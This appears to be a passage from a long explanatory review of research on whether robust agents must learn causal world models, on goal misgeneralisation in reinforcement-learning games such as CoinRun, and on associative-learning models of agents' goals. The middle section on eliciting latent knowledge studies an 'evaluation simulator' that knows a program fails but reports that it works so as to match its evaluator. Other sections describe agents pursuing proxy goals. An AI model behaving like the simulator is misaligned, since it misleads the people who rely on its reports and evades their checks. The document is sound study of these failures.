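*NewtPhys* (2026) found a related limit in large vision models. It trained small decoders to predict gravity from the features of ten pretrained models, using only videos with Earth-strength gravity. When the strength changed, the decoders still predicted gravity's direction well, but their estimates of its strength were badly wrong. Because the decoders were trained on only one strength, the errors may come from them and not from the pretrained models. The orbit transformer's forecasts are similarly hard to interpret because they were for systems much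 like those in its training data. Richens and Everitt's proof about adaptable agents makes the stronger assumption that the agents succeed under many distribution shifts.

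## A theorem that agents robust to enough shifts must have a causal model

Making good decisions as the environment changes is harder than forecasting only familiar kinds of systems, as the orbit transformer did. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its success. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's design or training, so it applies to both neural networks and human doctors.

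### Regret and local interventions

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram, a causal model with three kinds of variables. The decision is what the agent chooses, the utility is a number that measures how well the choice turned out, and the chance variables are everything else that matters. An arrow from a chance variable to the decision means the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

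Regret is the expected utility that the agent gives up by not following the best policy. After a shift σ,

regret(σ) = E[utility | best policy for σ] − E[utility | agent's policy for σ]

The shifts in the theorem are local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f depends only on v. It can fix the value, add a constant to it, or swap on and off. A mixture applies one of several local interventions, each with a set probability. Using more general shifts would mean assuming part of the causal structure. For example, an order to wear shorts only on sunny days makes no sense if shorts cause the sun, so using it as a test already rules out a graph in which they do.

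Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the chance variables. Its policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything upstream of the utility, including variables that the agent never observes. If P is a true probability and P′ the recovered one, then for every upstream variable

|P′(variable | its direct causes) − P(variable | its direct causes)| ≤ γ(δ)

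The bound γ(δ) is zero when regret is zero, and for small δ it grows in proportion to δ. An agent with zero regret reveals the exact graph. If the agent has some regret, the recovered graph may omit weak influences but contains no arrows that the true graph lacks.

The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require finely balanced parameters. For example, a variable might change the spread of the utility but not its average. It would then never affect the best choice, so no policy could reveal it.

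### Recovering a cause from a change of guess

Suppose a switch X controls a lamp Y unreliably. An agent that can see neither has to guess whether the lamp is on (Y = 1) or off (Y = 0), and it earns 1 for a correct guess. An observer knows this payoff and can describe any shift to the agent, but sees only the agent's guesses.

The observer describes a mixture: with probability q somebody turns the lamp off directly, and otherwise somebody sets the switch to on. At q = 0 the agent guesses "on", and at q = 1 it guesses "off". An agent with zero regret changes its guess at the point where both are equally good, which is where

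(1 − q) × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

If the change comes at q = 0.375, the unknown probability is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Two more mixtures complete the model:

| With probability q | Otherwise | Guess changes at | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp set to off | Switch set to on | q = 0.375 | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 0.80 |
| Lamp set to on | Switch set to off | q = 0.333 | P(Y = 0 given do(X = 0)) = 0.75 |
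| Lamp set to off | Nothing changed | q = 0.200 | P(Y = 1) = 0.625 |

Turning the switch on raises the probability that the lamp is lit from 0.25 to 0.80, so X influences Y. If these are the only two chance variables, the last row also gives the probability that the switch is on when nobody touches it, which is (0.625 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25), or about 0.68. The observer has recovered the whole causal model without seeing the lamp or the switch.

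An agent with some regret may change its guess a little early or late. With regret of up to 0.05, the change in the first row can come anywhere from about q = 0.34 to q = 0.41, so the estimate of 0.80 becomes a range from 0.76 to 0.84. Regret of up to 0.10 roughly doubles that range's width.

Longer causal chains work the same way. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the idea as an induction. To control the utility under many disturbances, an agent has to account for how the utility's direct causes affect it, then for what affects those causes, and so on upstream.

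Richens and Everitt tested a version of this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two possible decisions and two hidden binary variables. The procedure had to determine which hidden variable caused the other, so a random guess would be right half the time. When they allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right graph in about 90% of environments. They computed the agents' policies from the true model and then added errors, so the simulation measures how well the procedure tolerates mistakes, not whether any trained agent meets the theorem's conditions.

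They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy after any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.

### What the conditions exclude

The theorem implies that learning only from co-occurrence in one setting may not be enough for an agent to choose well under every shift. Two causal graphs can fit the sunny town's records equally well but predict different effects of ordering everyone to wear shorts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs a similar pair of models, which fit the same data but lead to different decisions once somebody fixes one of the variables. An agent that chose well under every shift would have to rule out one of the two models.

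Richens and Everitt conclude that some adaptation problems contain a hidden causal discovery problem. For example, a classifier that must choose well after interventions on features or labels generally needs training data that it can use to tell whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. Unlabelled examples from new settings can help, because if labels cause features, a change in how common each label is will usually change the distribution of features too.

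The theorem applies only to agents that do well under every mixture of local interventions on every chance variable, and few real agents come close to this. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts will have some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish how much.

It also excludes tasks in which one policy is best under every distribution. If the agent could see the lamp, it could report what it saw and would need no model of the switch. In the same way, a classifier that reliably recognises birds doesn't need to represent why gulls live near water. So the theorem has little bearing on tasks where the core feature is directly observable, and robust image classification alone would not be evidence of a causal model.

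The theorem also assumes that the agent receives a description of each shift, like a doctor who moves to a new ward and learns which treatment the patients there have had. The theorem still applies to an agent that copes without this description, because that agent could be given the description and ignore it. But working out which shift has occurred takes additional skill. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a method in which the agent jointly tracks its uncertainty about the current state of the environment and about the shift that may have altered it, and takes both into account when planning.

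A more serious qualification is that the theorem refers only to the policy an agent has after each shift, not to how the agent acquired it. An agent could relearn its task by trial and error in every new environment, using only covariational learning, and still reach low regret. An observer could reconstruct the causal model from the resulting policies, but the agent would not have had that model beforehand. The conclusion that an agent must already have causal knowledge therefore applies to agents that adapt without new data. When an agent can retrain, a causal model may matter more for how fast it adapts. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of a cause and its effect, and finds that the causal one adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

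Even if the network isn't retrained, the theorem concerns only what information it contains, not how it stores that information. A huge table listing the best guess for every shift would satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't establish that a probe would find a causal graph inside the network.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

In the lamp example, the agent's guess has no effect on the lamp. The original theorem covers only cases like this, where the decision may affect the utility directly but not through the environment. That condition excludes most of robotics and reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop it, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment.

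An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it is rewarded if the grass is wet but penalized for using water. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and all the probabilities in those relationships. For the sprinkler, that means knowing how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The observer can then infer from the agent's policies how likely rain is in each month.

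If the agent acts repeatedly, the observer needs to know only the effects within the same time step, and can recover later ones. Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that when several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the others. The workshop version assumes zero regret. The running time of its algorithm grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for an environment of realistic size, the result mainly shows that the information can be extracted in principle.

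*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the many shifts with many goals in a single, unchanging environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment, receives a goal, and tries to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent may fail often, as long as its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

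The proof relies on goals that offer a choice. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the robot is competent, the option it pursues is evidence about which one is more likely to succeed. With carefully designed choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

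√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent is half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. If it maintains that standard on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.10, and at 401 steps it is at most 0.05. An agent that maintains this standard on long goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it often fails, although rare transitions can remain poorly estimated. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimal only for the immediate next state need not reveal anything useful about these probabilities.

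This result covers imperfect agents that act on their environment, and it doesn't need any distribution shift. But the model it recovers is less detailed than a causal graph. It gives the effect of each action on the whole state, without showing which parts of the state influence which others.

### Why a world model does not settle the goal

All three proofs assume that the agent's goal is known. In the lamp example, the observer knew that the agent earned 1 for any correct guess. If it instead earned 2 for correctly guessing "on" and 1 for correctly guessing "off", a change of guess at q = 0.375 would imply that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.53, not 0.80. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with different worlds, depending on the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from an agent's policy and a model of its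 world. Their method infers the model from the policy and the goal, so neither method recovers both from the policy alone.

The converse theorem makes the separation between an agent's knowledge and its goal even clearer, because the same causal model can serve any utility. With a perfect causal model of the town, an ice-cream cart could maximise sales or find the largest crowd in shorts. An agent with complete causal knowledge can therefore still have learned a proxy goal.

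*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for an AI system that answers questions. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot observe. The paper represents the system's beliefs as a causal model. It counts an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to that model, and as truthful if it is correct.

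Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that a sufficiently capable agent's best guesses will be correct whenever its observations determine the answer. In those cases, its honest answers will also be true. The remaining problem is whether training makes the agent answer honestly.

In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent learns to judge whether code works, using a human engineer's verdicts as feedback. The engineer is right about every piece of code in training but would miss some subtler bugs. The agent could learn either to report whether the code works or to predict the engineer's verdict. They call an agent that predicts the verdict an evaluation simulator.

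| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no bug | Works | Works | Works |
| Training: obvious bug | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Later: subtle bug | Works | Fails | Works |

Both agents get a perfect score in training, and both can have the same accurate model of the code and the engineer. The evaluation simulator has the information that the last program fails, but answers that it works. Their impossibility theorem generalises this example. It has three conditions:

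1. Training rewards the answer that the evaluator considers most likely.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some on another distribution.
3. The training procedure is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof treats "give the correct answer" and "match the evaluator" as two utilities with the same best policies in training. An agent that is optimal everywhere for matching the evaluator passes every test in training, then gives wrong answers where the evaluator is mistaken. Friedl and colleagues first prove a general version for any two utilities that have the same best policies in training but recommend very different behaviour elsewhere.

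The framework also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that each question refers clearly to one of them, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it directly observes. These assumptions mostly make honesty easier to define, so relaxing them would probably not make the problem easier to solve. Indifference is the assumption most open to challenge. Real training has inductive biases, which might favour honest answers if reporting what the code does is simpler than also modelling the engineer, or might favour the simulator if the engineer relies on a few simple checks. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it gives no probability for either outcome and does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

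*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives limits on what an agent might do after a shift, without assuming that the agent has exactly the intended utility. But as Friedl and colleagues point out, it considers only proxies that remain correlated with the intended utility under the shift. The evaluation simulator is a problem because its proxy can lose that correlation.

Training on more distributions does not fully solve the problem either. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for cases where the new data include evaluator mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Every optimal agent is then an evaluation simulator, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward. More variety helps only where the feedback is correct. For example, developers could plant subtle bugs themselves, so that they know the right answer even when an engineer would miss the bug. That would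 separate the two goals for bugs of those kinds, but not necessarily for kinds nobody thought to plant.

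## A game agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right end. They then moved the coin to a random place within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

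This was among the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it to explain the term. The reward was correct on every training level, and the agent remained skilled after the change. But during training the coin was always at the end of the level, so pursuing either one earned the same reward.

### Separating a wrong goal from a lost skill

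Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent gets low reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To make "appears to pursue" measurable, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Either something pursuing a goal produced it, or an unoptimised policy did, meaning a fixed rule for responding to whatever is in view:

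p(τ | goal-directed) = Σ P(τ | goal R) × P(R), summed over possible goals

p(τ | unoptimised) = Σ P(τ | rule d) × P(d), summed over possible rules

P(R) and P(d) are the weights that each goal and rule has before anyone sees the path. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if its reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. Langosco and colleagues checked this on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths that they constructed to imitate different kinds of agent:

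| Behaviour in the new setting | −log p, goal-directed | −log p, unoptimised | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

Lower values of −log p mean a more probable path. The test correctly classifies the agent that goes to the old position as goal-directed, and the wandering agent's behaviour as a failure of capability. But it requires a list of every goal the agent might have, and the calculations soon become impractical in a complex environment. For the video games, Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a plausible goal based on the agent's behaviour.

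*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. In the new setting, the model's behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one, but the model must still be capable of the intended goal. "Capable" means that a little further tuning would be enough to make it perform the task. Friedl and colleagues use a stricter definition for their proofs, in which the agent is optimal for the intended utility on every training distribution and for a different utility on the new distributions. No agent in these games would meet that standard exactly, since even good ones sometimes die or get stuck.

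Shah and colleagues describe an agent that nobody designed to fail. It moves around a three-dimensional world, earning a reward for each coloured sphere it visits in the right order and a penalty for each mistake. In training, a partner often visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that too, and did far worse than a random policy. Its input included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which lowered its score much less than using its skills to follow the anti-expert had.

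### How completely the agent ignores the coin

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its score has to be compared with that of an agent that cannot see them. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed coins that had been moved somewhat less often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin had a slight influence. In a replication with a different training algorithm, Shah and colleagues found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping right, so any influence of the coin was weak. The researchers think the trained agent may owe its small advantage to avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

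When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level, including places where no coin had appeared in training.

### Cheese in a corner

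In another game, the agent is a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position in training within a square region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, but going to the corner first adds little time when the cheese is nearby, so training provides only a weak signal against doing so.

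In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of an agent, a simulated mouse, trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region of the maze. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps to it, although the mouse cannot walk through walls and so only the number of steps should matter.

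Halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The agent had apparently learned two goals and pursued one or the other depending on the layout, so it would be too simple to say that it had swapped the intended goal for a proxy.

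In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert and trained a second network to decide when it should. When that network received the screen image as input, it requested help 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. When it received only the agent's internal features, it requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin at all.

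The difference makes sense, because a mouse has to find cheese that moves around a region, while an agent whose coin is always at the wall can succeed without seeing it. The difference also complicates Shah and colleagues' definition, because if the agent has no representation of the coin, it is unclear whether a little tuning would make it collect coins.

### The yellow line

In another maze task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on position. When they tested it with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way). It had apparently learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

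Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this comparison. Shrinking the image to the size the network receives made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others that differed only in their random seed preferred the gem.

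Their explanation is that the network receives colour as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can learn to detect the yellow line through either channel, and which one it learns is arbitrary. An agent that relies on green will have trouble detecting a red line, whatever its shape. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the red line and the yellow gem. So the original result is weak evidence of a general bias towards colour. Brown and Young, who predict agents' goals from their training history, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes.

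### A policy and a value estimate that disagree

Each agent in these games outputs a value estimate as well as a policy. The value estimate predicts how much reward will follow from the current state, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the estimate predicted. Both outputs share most of the network's image-processing layers, so one might expect them to rely on the same feature.

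Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right, even though the value estimate typically peaked just before the wall. A policy that sought the states with the highest value would have stopped at the wall or returned to it.

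The reward forecast and the policy had therefore learned different proxies, "at the wall" and "move right", probably because they were trained to do different things. States near the wall came just before the reward, so an accurate forecast had to be high there. The policy only had to choose an action, and moving right was nearly always a good one. No training level continued beyond the wall, so training never corrected either output there.

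This is hard to reconcile with an agent that uses a single causal model of what produces reward. A covariational account fits better, provided it specifies which outcome each feature co-occurs with. It also means that anyone who inspected the value estimate to learn what the agent was pursuing would get the wrong answer.

### What each account makes of the 2%

On the causal account, touching the coin produces the reward, and moving the coin is the intervention that shows this. The designers always put the coin at the end wall in the original levels. Placing it randomly separates the coin from the wall without changing the rule for rewards. On the covariational account, the agent's position predicted the reward as well as the coin did and was easier to learn, because moving right brings the agent closer to the reward throughout the level, while the coin takes up only a few pixels. Since the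 coin was always at the wall in training, both accounts allow the agent to run past it when it is moved, but only the covariational account gives a reason to expect this.

A few exceptions should be enough to correct a learner that infers causes, as with the ice-cream cart. But a learner that tracks only covariation and corrects its errors can also learn from the 2% levels, so their success doesn't show that the agent infers causes.

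Suppose a learner follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with learning rates of 0.04 for the end of the level and 0.01 for the coin. After training only on ordinary levels, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.2. When the agent then reaches the end without the coin, the prediction is 0.8 and the reward is 0, so the strength of the end falls by 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032. The ordinary levels that follow restore the total to nearly 1, but a fifth of the restored amount goes to the coin, so the strength of the end falls by about 0.8% overall. Halving it takes about 90 levels in which the agent reaches the end without the coin, or about 4,500 levels in total if those make up 2%. The agents trained for 200 million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per attempt, so they made at least 200,000 attempts. The learning rates are invented, but the example shows that 2% can be enough to shift a learner with no causal model from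 the end of the level towards the coin.

Results at different percentages distinguish the accounts better. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built similar maze games and varied the share of training levels that separate the goal from the proxy. With ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least around 10% of training levels. In a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent this kind of error. Much longer training, reported only for the dish maze, made the agents just slightly more robust.

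A threshold as high as 10% is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents infer the cause from a few informative cases. A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows how weak the training signal can be. It assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that training finds a policy within ε of the best average reward. If the share of separating levels is at most ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet that standard. For example, ignoring the coin in the 2% of levels where it has moved lowers the average reward by at most 0.02. The theorem establishes only that such a policy is possible; whether training finds it depends on inductive bias, which may be why the corner and the dish have such different thresholds.

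### Keys and chests

In the remaining game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

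The proxy here was imperfect even in training, because a key earns nothing until the agent opens a chest with it. But a key, unlike the end wall in CoinRun, is also a genuine cause of reward. The most that an agent can earn is

chests opened = min(keys collected, chests reached)

In a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest, but in a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, keys beyond the fifth are useless. An agent that had learned the correct causal effect of picking up a key in the training mazes, but treated that effect as constant, would collect too many keys in the test mazes. To avoid this, it would have to represent how the effect of picking up a key depends on the number of keys it has and the number of chests.

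The causal account can therefore explain why the agent goes after spare keys, since its causal model could be right locally but too simple elsewhere. It does not explain why the agent also goes after the icons in the inventory, which it cannot pick up. A learner that associates the appearance of keys with reward would make that mistake. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that keys were easier to learn about because they provide more frequent feedback than chests do.

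Shah and colleagues found a similar result in a game where the agent earns a reward for apples and shields protect it from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes, after the monsters had gone. Their training data contained the information needed to distinguish the two goals, since they had earned some rewards for apples and none for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost the same as agents trained on the full 200 steps.

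### Remedies that add information

Adding varied levels at random is wasteful if the informative ones are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested training methods that look for levels on which the agent does badly compared with the best possible policy. The aim is to minimise the worst-case regret:

minimise over policies: the maximum, over all distributions of levels, of expected regret

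An adversary chooses the levels the agent trains on. If the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese far from the corner have high regret, so the adversary will choose more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best expected reward on any distribution of the available levels. This rules out serious goal misgeneralisation if the reward is correct on the informative levels and the adversary can find them.

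Practical versions achieve part of this. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all of them worked when 1% of the underlying levels were informative, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The strongest version edited promising levels to make similar ones and calculated regret exactly. It worked in all three games at every positive share of informative levels tested, down to 0.001%. But regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside such simple games. When the same method estimated regret from the best score seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game, where agents seldom reach a high score by chance and so regret is easy to underestimate. If no informative levels exist at the start, the adversary can help only if its edits can create them.

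Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that needs no rewards from the new levels. Their algorithm compares 50 unrewarded test levels with the training data and produces two candidate rewards, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end and getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursues the average of the two. Alternatively, a person looks at one image for each candidate and picks the right reward, which provides one bit of information.

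| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Unlike the ordinary agent, the last agent also trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, so practice may explain some of the gain. But it turned back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall, which is good evidence that its goal had changed. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and its algorithm is proprietary.

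A language model can also supply the missing information, because it has some background knowledge about why a mouse would seek cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of a mouse trained with cheese near the corner. In 80% of queries, its response described the cheese and the location as indistinguishable. They then ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two runs was better, and trained a reward model on its answers. Further training with this reward, in the original mazes, improved results for seven of the ten sizes tested for the region where cheese could appear. It did not help when the cheese was always in one spot, because the new reward could not distinguish the cheese from the corner in those mazes either.

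Trinh and colleagues let agents ask for help when they were uncertain, which raised the agents' scores. But agents that judged uncertainty from their choice of action asked mostly at the far wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as a method that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's view of the level.

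## Maze agents whose goals follow an associative learning rule

In the games with coins, cheese and keys, researchers trained an agent, changed the levels, and then worked out what goal it had been pursuing. Brown and Young tried to predict the goal in advance, using only a record of which objects had earned the agent its reward. Their method closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so it is the most direct test so far of a covariational account of learned goals.

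### Twelve goals and 276 choices

Each agent was an image-processing network with 4.8 million parameters that viewed an 8 × 8 maze from above. During an agent's training, the maze contained one object, which was the same in every episode. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy further on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 agents with two stages of training, and 108 in all.

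Each test maze contained two objects, and the result was which one the agent reached first, or neither if it reached none within 200 steps. A new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects and 276 pairs, and every agent ran 100 times on each pair. These agents had never had to choose between objects, so their training did not directly determine what they would do.

The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Choices are coherent if one score per object is enough to predict the choices between all pairs, as with the strength ratings of text features. For example, an agent that chooses A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1 should choose A over C by 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure also includes another 190 agents that trained with a second, unrewarded object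 in the maze.

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Early goals also persisted. After training on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, an agent still strongly valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and kept the agent from valuing the new feature as much. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young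 saw no strong effect of order when they did not.

### Training as repeated projection

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young propose a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's millions of parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks.
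2. Compute the object's value, v = φ · Sw. The saliency matrix S is the same for every agent and determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
3. Turn values into choices. An agent alone with an object reaches it with probability eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). With two objects, the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the proportion eᵛ¹ : eᵛ² : 1.
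4. For each training stage, adjust w in small steps to raise the probability of reaching the goal, with a bonus for randomness weighted by τ. The next stage starts from the w that the last one produced.

Each step changes w by

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

where p is the probability of reaching the goal. The first factor is proportional to 1/τ − v, the gap between a target value and the current one, just as the Rescorla-Wagner rule uses the gap between the outcome and the total prediction. The step is zero when v reaches the target. Since every step within a stage points in the same direction, the whole stage amounts to a single move:

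new w = old w + (1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|² × Sᵀφ

This is a projection, meaning that w moves by the shortest route to a point where the goal has its target value.

Suppose all features are equally salient, so that an object's value is simply the sum of its features' values, and suppose the target is 2 and every value starts at zero. Training on a red cross has to add 2 in total, so red and cross gain 1 each. A blue cross is then already worth 1. Training on it has to add only 1 more, which blue and cross share equally:

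| Training | Red | Cross | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage changes it, and blue gains half the value it would have had without the first stage. The old goal, the red cross, now has a value of 2.5, and the current goal has a value of only 2. If offered both, this agent would choose the old one in 62% of the episodes in which it reached either. If the second goal were a blue ring, all four features would end with a value of 1 whichever goal came first, which fits the finding that order matters little when goals share no feature.

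The same geometry also appears outside reinforcement learning. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows that training a linear model on one task after another also makes the smallest change that fits each new task, provided the model has more parameters than the task can determine. Persistence and inhibition can therefore both result from a bias toward small changes, without any special mechanism for protecting goals.

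With the unequal saliencies that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, and starting from zero, a single stage of training would divide the goal's value as follows:

| Goal | Share for colour | Share for shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Blue ring | 44% | 56% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |

The saliency matrix also represents confusion between features. In the fitted model, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, presumably because the two look alike at 16 × 16 pixels.

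### Blocking

When an old feature inhibits learning about a new one, psychologists call it blocking. *Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) describes the original experiment, in which Leon Kamin paired white noise with a shock, then paired both the noise and a light with the same shock. Rats that had gone through the first phase learned little about the light. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this is because the noise already predicted the shock, which left almost no error for the light to reduce. In the maze example, the cross corresponds to the noise and blue to the light. The blocking is only partial because the cross had just half of the target value after the first stage, and red had the other half.

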